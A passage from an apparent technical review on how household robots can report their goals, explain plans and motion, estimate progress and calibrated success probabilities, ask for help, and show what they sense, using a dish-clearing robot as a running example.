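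The software took about half a second to compute a movement when the robot's base stayed still, and a few seconds when the base could move. This is fast enough to use during a chore. But the method covers only tasks in which the hand gets stuck. It can't show that the robot failed to grip a plate or that its camera missed a tumbler. It also doesn't help an owner who is about to go out, because the robot can't show a limit until it reaches it.

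### Where the goal is stored

A robot can report its goal only if its controller stores one. A reactive plan does, and its active elements, such as "clear the table", "load a bowl" and "close the hand", describe exactly what the robot is doing now. They are less informative about what it will do next, because that depends on what its sensors detect at that point.

A symbolic planner works out a sequence of steps before the robot moves. Its model of the task lists the facts that are true now, the facts that must be true at the end, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action. The goal is therefore stored explicitly, for example as "every dish is in the rack", and the robot can report it along with the remaining steps.

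Some planners can also explain a change of goal. Sado and colleagues describe one called ARTUE, which records what should be true after each step. When an observation doesn't match that record, the software looks for an explanation and may choose a new goal. If the dishes robot worked like this and found the dishwasher full of clean plates, it could report why it had switched to unloading them.

A robot running a learned policy may have no stored goal to report, but it could repeat the instruction it received. This is a fair answer when the instruction is valid. When Jang and colleagues gave two models the instruction for a different task in the same scene, the models completed that task in 92% and 96% of scenes. With an empty instruction, each model tended towards one or two tasks of its own. Several usually put the bowl on the plate, while another put it on top of the cabinet. In these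 cases the robot had no instruction to repeat and no internal statement of its goal to read out. Jang and colleagues argue that a robot should explicitly represent what it is about to do and whether to start now, and should act on that representation.

Researchers can train a learned policy to describe what it is about to do. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, trained a vision-language model on recordings of a robot arm pushing coloured blocks around a board. For each image, the model outputs both a short description of the next step, such as "move green circle towards center", and the movement itself.

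In many of their comparisons, the movements came closer to the expert's when the model also wrote a description. But the movements were poor in every version. The best average score was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the same direction as the expert's movement and 0 means an unrelated one. Wulff and colleagues also warn that nothing guarantees that the description matches the movement. A robot trained this way could say it is reaching for a bowl while reaching for a glass. Even when the two match, the stated goal may not be what caused the movement.

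### Correcting the owner's model

A sensible plan can look foolish to someone who knows the robot's goal but not its constraints. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a correction to the person's mental model. They describe earlier planners' explanations as a soliloquy, because they justify a plan only in terms of the planner's own model.

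One definition of an explanation compares two models of the same task, the robot's (M_R) and the person's (M_H). The robot's plan is optimal in M_R, but a better plan exists in M_H, so the person is puzzled. An explanation is a set of changes that make parts of M_H match M_R. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the changed M_H, and the smallest complete set is called a minimally complete explanation.

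Suppose the dishes robot lifts the blue bowl off the table, sets it down on the counter, grips it again by the rim and puts it in the rack. The owner expected two steps, lifting the bowl and putting it in the rack. If every step costs the same, the robot's plan looks twice as expensive as it should be. The two models differ in three ways:

| Fact | Owner's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Grip after lifting a bowl off a crowded table | By the rim | By the side |
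| Grip needed to put a bowl in the rack | Any | By the rim |
| Where wine glasses go | Either rack | Upper rack only |

If the robot explains only that it must hold the bowl by the rim to load it, the owner will still think two steps are enough, because the owner believes the robot already holds it that way. If it explains only that it lifted the bowl by the side, the owner will think any grip works. An owner who knows both facts can see that the four-step plan is the shortest one that works. The fact about wine glasses is true but irrelevant, so the robot leaves it out.

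Chakraborti and colleagues' software finds such a set by searching through possible versions of the person's model, one change at a time. They also define a longer kind of explanation that stays complete no matter how much more the person learns about the robot's model.

This is an attractive way to decide which details to omit, because the test is whether the person would still be puzzled without them. But the method assumes that the software already has the person's model, in the same format as the robot's, and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. Neither is likely when the person is simply watching the robot at home. There may also be several equally small explanations that users don't value equally, according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020).

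The method also assumes the robot's model is correct. If the rack would accept a bowl held by the side, the explanation would give the owner the same mistaken belief as the robot.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an approach that relies less on guessing what the user believes. The user asks a question such as "why not put it straight into the rack?", and the software turns the question into an extra constraint on the plan. For the blue bowl, the constraint would be that the bowl must never touch the counter. The planner would find either no workable plan or only a less efficient one, and the owner could compare the result with the original plan.

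### Why this path and not that one?

A symbolic plan isn't detailed enough to answer an owner's questions about the route the arm takes. A motion planner is software that computes a path for the robot's joints. It searches for the path that minimizes some quantity, such as movement, while meeting constraints, such as reaching the target without hitting anything.

Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built two planners that can answer the question "why path A rather than path B?". The user draws path B, and one of the planners checks whether it breaks any constraint. If it does, the planner finds C, the nearest path that doesn't, and prompts the user to confirm that they meant C. It then compares how well A and C meet the planner's objective. If A does better, the planner gives that as the explanation. If C is at least as good,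 the planner reports that it would have needed a starting guess closer to C to find it.

In one simulated test, a Toyota robot reached for a handle, and a hypothetical user asked why the arm hadn't approached from the front. The path the user had drawn would have hit an object behind the robot, so the robot's planner proposed a similar path that avoided the collision and explained that its original path scored lower on its cost function.

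In another case, a robot failed to reach a water tap. The planner reported that the task would be possible if the speed limit were removed and the target were moved 15 centimetres.

A third explanation was that the planner had run out of time. It had searched for 10 seconds, and with 30 seconds it would have found the path the user expected. Lack of time causes many of a robot's odd-looking movements, and an owner would be unlikely to guess this. But the explanation took about half a minute to compute, because the planner had to run the longer search first.

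Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 roboticists with at least a year's experience of motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for every explanation, compared with 4 for how well their usual planners explained failures. These ratings are encouraging, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations helped the experts predict the robot's next path. One participant thought a layperson would find the handle explanation's wording hard to understand. Others wanted the planner to give the reason the expected path took longer to find, such as a narrow gap.

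Asking the question is also difficult. In the experiments, the researchers drew path B by setting the robot's joints at several points, which no owner would do in everyday use. They also doubt that model reconciliation would work well here, because it is hard to know which obstacles or joint limits a user has overlooked.

### Motion that reveals the goal

A robot can avoid some questions about its goal by moving so that the goal is obvious. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When a hand reaches directly for one of two glasses that stand close together, its motion is predictable but not very legible, because for most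 of the way the hand could be heading for either glass.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for the goal that an observer infers from a partial path. It assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. If the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability of a goal G is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

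Here C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the cost of the lowest-cost path to G from the point in brackets. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching G via Q with the cost of going there directly, so a goal becomes less likely as the detour through Q gets bigger.

Suppose a bowl and a glass stand 20 centimetres apart, each 40 centimetres from the robot's hand. Both are equally likely targets, and the cost is 1 for every 10 centimetres. Halfway along the direct path to the bowl, the hand is 20 centimetres from the bowl and 24.5 from the glass, and the formula gives the bowl a probability of 61%. If the hand instead swings out by 7 centimetres, away from the glass, it is 19.5 centimetres from the bowl and 29.3 from the glass, and the probability rises to 73%. This lengthens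 the whole path from 40 centimetres to about 42.

To plan a legible path, the software averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, giving more weight to the early part, and adjusts the path to raise this average. This calculation produces exaggerated movements without anyone having programmed the robot to exaggerate.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human. Some had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewards early correct guesses, legible paths averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would score 2.5.

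Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations, and the direct path scored higher for the dot and the human but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each expected a different path for a different reason. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, so it may work less well for an unfamiliar machine.

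Too much exaggeration is also confusing. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, the researchers varied how far a dot could depart from the most efficient path. Legibility improved up to a point and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither object. The videos in the second experiment lasted 28 seconds, far longer than a household robot should take to reach for a bowl, so legible motion may help people less at normal speed.

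Legible motion also takes longer. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people steered a robot that inferred their goal and showed its guess by how it moved. Legible motion increased the average task time from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds, or 12%, but users put in 27% less effort. At that rate, it would add about 24 seconds to clearing 20 dishes, which seems worthwhile only if someone is working next to the robot. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a planner for robots that pass pedestrians. It gives more weight to legibility when the robot's intention is ambiguous and to efficiency otherwise.

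The main advantage of legible motion is that the user doesn't have to read or listen to a message. A person beside the robot is probably already watching its hand and can infer the goal before the movement ends. But the motion conveys only which of a few visible objects the robot is heading for, not that it plans to clear the whole table or why it chose the bowl first. Legible motion can also increase the risk of an accident. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than the direct one. Computing a legible path also requires the true goal from the start, so a learned policy with no stored goal would need another source for it, such as the slow layer's current subtask.

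## How can a robot report its progress and its reliability?

Once an owner knows that the dishes robot's goal is to clear the whole table, they will want to know how far it has got and how likely it is to finish. Robots usually report both as percentages, and both are easy to misread.

### Counting steps or measuring time

The simplest progress report is a count. If 12 of the 20 dishes are in the rack, the robot reports that it is 60% done. But suppose it loaded the plates first, at one minute each, and the eight remaining items, such as wine glasses, take three minutes each. The robot has worked for 12 minutes and has 24 to go, so it is 33% done when measured by time. An owner who sees "60%" after 12 minutes will expect to wait another eight minutes.

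Both figures are correct. An owner can use the count to see how many dishes they would have to do by hand if the robot stopped now, and the time to see when the table will be free. The robot needs to state which figure it is reporting.

A robot that follows a plan can easily count completed steps, because its software can tick off each one. With a learned policy, a second model has to recognise the steps on video. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) describes a model that keeps a written list of completed and remaining steps, updates it as new frames arrive, and reports the share completed. The model may also merge, split or reorder steps. If it splits "load the glasses" into eight steps halfway through, the percentage will fall even though nothing has gone wrong.

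Software that measures progress by time has to estimate how long the rest of the task will take. In *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities*, Zoppellari, Becattini and colleagues (2026) trained a model on footage of about 300 demonstrations of six tasks, such as washing a pan, from three cameras on a robot's head and arms. The model's estimates of the share of time elapsed were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 10.0 points for a baseline that ignored the images and only counted frames. The baseline did this well because the demonstrations of each task took similar amounts of time.

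A model may also learn to count frames. To check for this, the researchers showed their models only the last quarter of a task. One model trained on complete videos was off by 61 points, presumably because it mistook the start of the clip for the start of the task. Training on random segments at varying frame rates reduced the best model's error in the last quarter from 6.8 to 4.8 points, but raised its error on whole videos from 4.9 to 5.5. This seems worthwhile for a home, where people interrupt robots.

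Defining progress as elapsed time also has a flaw, because a robot that spends a minute failing to open the dishwasher counts as having made progress.

### Progress that can go backwards

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, let progress fall when something goes wrong. They collected 3,156 recordings of a real robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles, and marked each stage and each mistake, such as a dropped object. The target for their model, REMORA, rises steadily within a stage and falls during a mistake. If progress stands at v and has been rising by α per video frame, a mistake lasting L frames lowers it each frame by

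β = min(α, v/L)

After the mistake, the target climbs again towards the end of the stage. The size of the drop depends on how long the mistake lasted, not on how much it matters to the owner. A bowl that slips for two seconds lowers the target by up to two seconds' worth of progress, whether it lands on a cushion or breaks on the floor.

A single image can also fit two stages of a task. A robot holding a bottle may be about to scan it or may have just scanned it. If those stages correspond to 30% and 70% progress, their average of 50% matches neither. REMORA therefore gives a probability to each of 201 levels of progress and picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. In the bottle task, the average error was 3.3 points with this method and 6.0 with the median. In the parcel task, the error was 1.1 points. SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, had errors of 3.5 points in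 the bottle task and 1.8 in the parcel task.

These errors are small, but every recording ended in success, so we can't tell from them what REMORA would report during a run that never finishes, which is when an absent owner most needs to know. People must also label stages and mistakes for each new task.

General-purpose models need no such labels but are less accurate. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 vision-language models could estimate progress on a task from a demonstration and a single image taken partway through. GPT-5, one of the strongest models they tested, had an average error score of 19.9, where 0 is perfect. A much smaller model that they trained for this purpose scored 15.3. When the image came from a different camera angle than the demonstration, GPT-5's error rose from 14.6 to 20.5. Newer models may do better, but a robot moving around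 a kitchen will see almost everything from new angles.

Some robots already have another source of progress estimates in their value function, a model that scores how promising a situation is so that a policy can learn from its own attempts. The value function in *π∗0.6* (2025), a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, learns to predict the number of steps left until success, written as a negative number. For runs that fail, it learns to predict a large negative number.

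A score that counts each step as −1 and a failed run as −1,000 combines delay and the risk of failure in one number. A situation that always leads to success in 190 steps scores −190. A situation that leads to success in 100 steps nine times out of ten, and otherwise to failure, has the same average score: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −190. A combined score is fine for training, but the owner would want to go and help only in the second situation. A robot should therefore report progress and reliability separately.

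### From one dish to twenty

A reliability figure is of little use to an owner who doesn't know what it refers to. Suppose the robot gets 98% of dishes into the rack unbroken. If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 dishes survive is 0.98^20, or 67%. Once 12 are safely in, the chance that the remaining eight survive is 0.98^8, or 85%. The robot's maker would probably rather advertise the 98% than either of the lower figures.

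A robot's failures in a home are often not independent. For example, a greasy lens affects every dish that evening. In the extreme case, a robot that succeeds with 98% of dishes overall might fail with every dish on 2% of evenings and with none on the other 98%. To predict how a whole evening will go, the maker has to record results by evening as well as by dish.

The 98% figure also needs evidence, and a few trials provide little. Suppose the robot has loaded 50 wine glasses without breaking any. If its true failure rate were 6%, it would still have about a 4.5% chance of doing this (0.94^50), so by the usual 95% standard, the trials rule out only failure rates above about 6%. At a 6% failure rate, the robot would have only a 29% chance of loading 20 glasses without breaking any. To show that the failure rate is below 2%, the maker would need about 149 glasses in a row without a failure,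 and more trials if any broke.

### Three ways to estimate a probability of success

An owner may ask why the robot chose one action over another, which an overall average doesn't explain. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposed answering with each action's probability of success. The paper dealt with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring rewards. Such software already stores a Q-value for each action in each situation. This is the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. But telling an owner that going right has a Q-value of 0.744 isn't much use.

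The first method stores past episodes and counts:

P = T_s / T_t

T_t is the number of times the robot has taken an action in a given situation, and T_s is the number of those times that were part of a successful episode. If the robot has gripped a wet glass by the stem 40 times and 30 of those episodes succeeded, P is 75%. P is easy to explain and check, but the stored record keeps growing. Early attempts also count as much as recent ones, so P lags behind when the robot improves.

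The second method learns the probability alongside the Q-values, using one extra number for each action in each situation. After every action, the software updates this number:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

In this formula, s and a are the current situation and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones. The flag φ is 1 if the task has just succeeded and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the estimate changes. Cruz and colleagues used α = 0.3. If the current estimate is 60% and the estimate for the next situation and action is 90%, the new estimate is 60 + 0.3 × 30, or 69%.

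The third method needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-value directly:

P = (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1), limited to the range from 0 to 1

R is the reward for finishing the task, and σ allows for actions that have random results.

Cruz and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated robot that had to cross several rooms to reach a table, while some doors led out of the building and ended the attempt. They trained 20 copies for 300 episodes and used the first method as the reference. The second method typically differed from it by 10 to 13 percentage points and the third by 7 to 10. A copy of the reference with added random noise differed by 13 to 16 points, so the second method was only slightly closer to the reference than the noisy copy was, though it followed the reference's rises and falls much more closely.

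The third method's good result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the shape of its curve to fit the other two. Its estimate also falls with distance from the reward, even if the risk of failure stays the same. The researchers set the Q-values to shrink by 10% for every step between the robot and its reward, so for a robot that never fails, the formula gives about 77% when the goal is 10 steps away, 54% at 20 steps, and 0% at 44. This hardly matters in a building with six rooms. But clearing 20 dishes takes far more than 44 steps, so a flawless dishes robot with one reward at the end would initially report no chance of success.

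The researchers also applied this formula to a simulated arm that sorted six objects. The formula gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left, but the researchers did not compare these figures with how often the arm succeeded.

### When is "80%" correct?

One task can't show that a stated probability was wrong, because a robot that reports 80% and then drops the bowl may simply have been unlucky. The test is what happens over many tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) define perfect calibration as

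P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

where C is the robot's stated confidence and Y is 1 if the task succeeds. Of all the tasks that the robot rates at 80%, it should complete 80%.

To measure a robot's calibration, researchers group its tasks by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose the dishes robot rates 50 tasks at 90% and completes 40 of them, and rates another 50 at 60% and completes 30. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the error is 5 points, or 0.05.

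A low calibration error doesn't by itself make a robot's reports useful. In the home trials described earlier, Figure's robots completed 56% of chores. A robot that reported "56%" before every chore would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its owner wouldn't have known which chores to watch. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the robot's reported confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and confident predictions lower the score when they are right and raise it when they are wrong.

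### How well do learned policies know their chances?

Some vision-language-action models choose each movement from a fixed set of options and give every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and treated the result as the robot's confidence that the whole task would succeed. They tested four models, some in compressed versions, on sets of simulated household tasks, with 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set.

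Before the first movement, the calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and results, ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The highest error came from OpenVLA on a set of longer tasks, of which it completed 53%. That gap of 38 percentage points is too large for an owner to rely on the model's confidence.

Among the combinations tracked over time, calibration was best about halfway through a task. It often got worse again near the end, because the probabilities concern the next movement, not the task's outcome. After knocking over a bottle, a policy can still assign a high probability to its next hand movement. Averaging the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction improved calibration, reducing OpenVLA's calibration error by as much as 40%.

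Many newer policies produce continuous movements and have no such probabilities to average, but researchers can examine the model's internal features instead. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports that, in policies trained only to imitate demonstrations, these features contain information about whether an attempt will succeed. This information was still detectable when the researchers compared runs of the same task at the same timestep, so it wasn't just a measure of elapsed time.

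In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used internal features to estimate how familiar a situation is. They labelled every moment of the successful demonstrations with a random list of +1s and −1s, and trained a small network to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, the network's best guess for a common situation is the average of many conflicting labels, which is close to zero. A rare situation has few labels to average, so the output stays large. If a situation occurs n times, the expected squared output, averaged over the list, is 1/n. The network also accounts for the robot's progress through the task, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but worrying after one.

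The software averages this unfamiliarity over the run so far, or takes its maximum, and converts it to a probability of success using a curve fitted to past successes and failures. In simulation, a failed run received lower confidence than a successful one 88% of the time. Always predicting the average success rate had a lower calibration error (0.017 compared with 0.062), but it cannot separate failures from successes.

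Huang and colleagues then ran 151 trials on a real robot arm. The average calibration error over three tasks was 0.104. The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with those of a constant guess, calculated here from the success rate in the same trials.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on the table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
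| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant guess did slightly better than the robot's confidence estimate on every task. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows the success rate in advance. The sample is also small, at about 50 trials per task. But an estimate that reliably distinguished good runs from bad ones should still have done better than a constant guess. On this evidence, the robot's track record on a task would help an owner predict success at least as well as its confidence in a particular run.

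The curve also has to be fitted to data from the setting where the robot will work. In simulation, the researchers refitted it for each set of changes to the lighting, layout or objects. They did this using runs with known outcomes, which a robot in a new home does not have yet.

### Asking for help

An uncertain robot can stop and ask its owner a question instead of reporting a probability. The best question depends on what the robot is uncertain about. If it doesn't know which of four glasses the owner meant, the owner can tell it. If it isn't sure it can grip the glass, the owner may have to get up and help.

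KnowNo, a method by Ren and colleagues (2023) that Zollo and Zemel summarise, deals with the first kind of uncertainty in planners built on language models. The planner scores several possible next steps. Its developers set a cut-off beforehand, using examples with known answers, so that the steps above it include a right one in, say, 90% of cases. If only one step passes, the robot goes ahead, and if several do, it asks. This technique, called conformal prediction, has a statistical guarantee that holds only for situations like those in the examples. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) cover both kinds of uncertainty with a separate checker that decides whether the robot should act, ask a question, or request help with the movement itself.

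In 300 simulated runs by Huang and colleagues, a policy succeeded 88.7% of the time on its own. When it briefly handed control to an expert policy in the 10% of runs with the lowest confidence, success rose to 94.7%. Handing over in a random 9% of runs raised it to only 89.7%, so the choice of runs mattered. Success was 92.0% with handovers in 30% of runs, so more help wasn't always better. The researchers also chose the runs after seeing each one from beginning to end, which a robot can't do during a real task.

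A robot that has to decide during a task whether to stop needs a confidence threshold. Zollo and Zemel tried one on a simulated robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot when its confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and its hand was close to an object. In one run, this would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence started low but recovered while the hand was still at a safe distance, and the robot succeeded. In a third, the rule would have interrupted a grasp that succeeded. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the rule would be right.

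False alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Suppose the robot fails on 10 evenings out of 100, and its rule for stopping to ask for help catches eight of them but also stops it on 18 of the 90 good evenings. The rule is fairly good, yet 18 of the robot's 26 requests for help would be unnecessary, and an owner might well start ignoring the requests.

### What people do with reliability information

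Even well-calibrated figures help only if people act on them sensibly. The experiments that Theodorou and colleagues drew on for this part of their definition were about target detection, not household robots.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more.

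Theodorou and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback about failures helps people to calibrate their trust. But in the original study, the explanation increased people's reliance on the aid even when that wasn't warranted. If the dishes robot explains that it sometimes drops glasses because of glare from the window, its owner may also excuse drops on dark evenings, when glare can't be the reason. So even a robot that explains its failures still needs to report how often they happen.

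In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied aids that help soldiers identify targets. Theodorou and colleagues report that Wang's team recommended alerting users to conditions that affect the system's reliability and giving them constant access to measurements of its reliability in the current situation. A household robot, for example, would report how reliably it handles glassware under the current lighting rather than how reliably it has handled all dishes since January.

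Research with robots is closer to the dishes robot's case but doesn't settle how to report reliability. Cruz and colleagues describe an experiment by Ning Wang and colleagues with a simulated human-robot team, in which explanations improved both trust and team performance. Cruz and colleagues' own test with people was only a proof of concept, in which a real robot explained its moves to a user with either a Q-value or a probability of success, such as a 95.8% chance of reaching the table. They expected the probability to be clearer, which seems likely, but they say they would need further experiments with people of different backgrounds to draw conclusions.

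### A number, a word or a colour?

None of these studies compared a number, a word and a colour for the same household robot. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Sanders and colleagues, summarised by Cruz and colleagues, that varied both the medium in which a robot communicated and the amount of information it gave. It found no significant difference in understanding between the media, so the choice between a number, a word and a colour rests mostly on argument.

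Somebody can check a number. An owner, or more realistically a consumer group, can collect all the tasks that a robot rated at 80% and count the successes. Nobody can check "likely" this way unless the maker defines it, and two owners may interpret it quite differently. But numbers can look more precise than they are. The "95.8%" in Cruz and colleagues' test came from the third method, which typically missed its reference by 7 to 10 points in simulation.

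A colour is quicker to read than a number, which helps somebody glancing at the robot from across the kitchen. However, whoever sets the threshold for a green light is deciding how much risk is acceptable. A 95% chance of success may be good enough for a mug but not for heirloom crystal, and the maker doesn't know which is on the table. Colours make more sense if the owner can set the threshold, perhaps with a stricter one for glassware.

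For an owner who is deciding whether to go out, a count from the robot's own record may work best, such as "48 of the last 50 cups went in unbroken". It shows both the success rate and how much evidence there is. By the standard calculation, 48 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate from 86% to over 99%. Few owners would work that out, but most can see that 48 out of 50 is better evidence than 2 out of 2. If the robot reported only the percentages, 96% and 100%, the 2 out of 2 would look better.

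## How can a robot show what it senses and report the unexpected?

A robot with a good record of handling cups can still fail if its camera has missed the tumbler behind the jug. The owner of the dishes robot could check by asking what it senses, and the robot could answer at several levels. It could show the raw readings, which are the camera's pixels and the forces in the arm's joints. It could list the objects its software has detected from those readings, such as "jug, 97%" and "tumbler, 41%", where the percentage is the software's confidence in the label. Or it could report the particular reading that triggered a decision, for example that the arm stopped because a hand came within 20 centimetres of it.

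An owner worried about the tumbler needs to see the object list, and one who wonders why the arm stopped needs to know what triggered the stop. Raw readings mostly interest developers, but anybody can see from the camera picture that grease covers half the lens, which the object list doesn't reveal.

In a reactive plan, triggers are easy to find. Theodorou and colleagues describe how a developer can follow the trace of plan elements back to the sensory input that triggered them. In a learned policy, the whole image feeds into every movement, so there may be no single reading to identify as the trigger.

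### What office workers remembered about sensors

Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, followed eight office workers for six weeks to see how people without technical training interpret sensor information. A screen outside each manager's door showed a colour between red and green to indicate how interruptible the manager was. Software estimated this from sound, keyboard and mouse activity, open windows and nearby wireless access points. One of two groups also saw up to three of the readings that contributed most to the estimate, such as "talking detected". The estimate changed continuously, but the researchers updated the screen only every 20 seconds so people had time to read it.

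The extra information made little difference. When workers learned about a sensor from the screen one week, they almost never mentioned it the next, except for sound. Both groups named fewer sensors as the weeks passed, but about as many correct ones at the end (2.0 on average) as at the start (2.1). They dropped wrong guesses mostly by watching how the display behaved, but this sometimes misled them. One worker ruled out sound, which the software did use, because the colour hadn't changed when she talked in her manager's office. Another believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand, and took the listed readings as the manager's justification.

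The list was also incomplete, because Tullio and colleagues showed only readings that people could interpret. For one manager, answers based on those readings alone were right 86.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the full set.

Theodorou and colleagues conclude from this study that people without a technical background neither understand nor retain information from technical inputs such as sensors. That is a strong conclusion to draw from eight people, especially since they did remember sound. Tullio and colleagues suggest that people may remember familiar things like conversation more easily than window events, or that they need more exposure. A robot's message such as "I can't see behind the jug" is closer to conversation than to wireless access points, and its owner has to remember it only until the table is clear.

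The workers often complained that the system couldn't detect whether the manager was in the room, so it sometimes invited people to interrupt the manager when the office was empty. For a household robot too, a short list of what it can't sense may be more useful than a long list of what it can.

### Displaying what the robot hears and sees

People don't have to remember a reading that is always on display, but it competes for their attention. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, studied visitors talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest, at a science museum in Paris. Once a speaker had been silent for a fifth of a second, the tablet displayed the words the speech recogniser had picked up. Eye-tracking showed that people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures as a conversation went on.

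In two encounters that Rudaz and Licoppe analysed in detail, people accepted something the robot said or did until they read the transcript, and then treated the same behaviour as a mistake. Showing the transcript may spoil a chat with a museum robot, but an owner who has said "leave the glasses" would want to know that the dishes robot heard "load the glasses".

The shift in gaze matters more for a robot with moving arms, because somebody reading a display on its chest isn't watching its hands. Gaze doesn't measure mental workload or how well people follow what is happening around them, so the display might still be worth the distraction. An augmented-reality overlay, like the one in the Bath group's phone app ABOD3-AR, could at least show the information and the robot on the same screen.

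Rudaz and Licoppe describe an earlier experiment in which Pepper's tablet displayed what the robot perceived around it, its goals and its current actions. Several of the results favoured the display, but people rated the robot's communication skills higher without it.

### The privacy cost

Anyone standing near Pepper could read what somebody had just said to it. The office screens revealed less, since they showed people in the corridor that a manager was talking but not what about. Even so, some managers had reservations about showing their photographs on the screens, and one worker assumed that the system had no cameras because they would be "too Big Brother". The study was about something else, so these remarks are weak evidence of what people would accept at home.

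Storing sensor data is riskier than showing it live, because a thief could get months of it at once. But a robot that stores no data can't tell its owner later whether it ever saw the tumbler.

One compromise is to store the object list and the triggers, and to delete images after 30 seconds unless something goes wrong. An entry could be as short as "tumbler, 41%, behind jug, 19:42". Still, a year of such entries would show when the family eats, when it is away and how many wine glasses it uses. The robot would also keep more video if its software flagged problems more often.

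### Readings that don't fit the prediction

To detect an unexpected event, the software can predict its next readings and compare them with the real ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, use a score of this kind. Five small neural networks predict how the robot's joints and hand will move, given its previous position and the action it took. The score is

z² = (1/d) × Σ (x_j − μ_j)² / v_j, summed over d readings

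Here x_j is the measured change in a reading, and μ_j is the average change the networks predicted. The expected variance v_j includes both ordinary noise and disagreement between the networks, so a surprise counts for less where the predictions are usually poor.

Suppose the dishes robot is lifting a bowl. The software predicts that the hand will rise 20 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the fingers will stay still, with a standard deviation of 1. The hand rises 19 millimetres, but the fingers close by 5. The hand contributes (1/2)², or 0.25, and the fingers contribute 5², or 25, so the score, which is the mean of the two, is 12.6. In normal operation it should average about 1.

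The software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold from successful runs alone, so developers don't need examples of every possible failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold during the task because its detector's scores rise and fall even when nothing is wrong.

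A score of 12.6 could have several causes. The bowl may have slipped, it may have given way because it is soft plastic, or a finger sensor may be faulty. The software can detect a fault with only a model of normal operation, but to diagnose one it also needs a description of the readings each possible fault would produce, and some faults produce the same readings. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) write in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* that a robot may have to re-create the situation in a simulator to find the cause of an anomaly in what it perceived.

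### Who gets the blame

If a robot offers no explanation, people come up with their own. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) recounts that when a hospital's delivery robot behaved inexplicably, nurses blamed co-workers for disturbing it.

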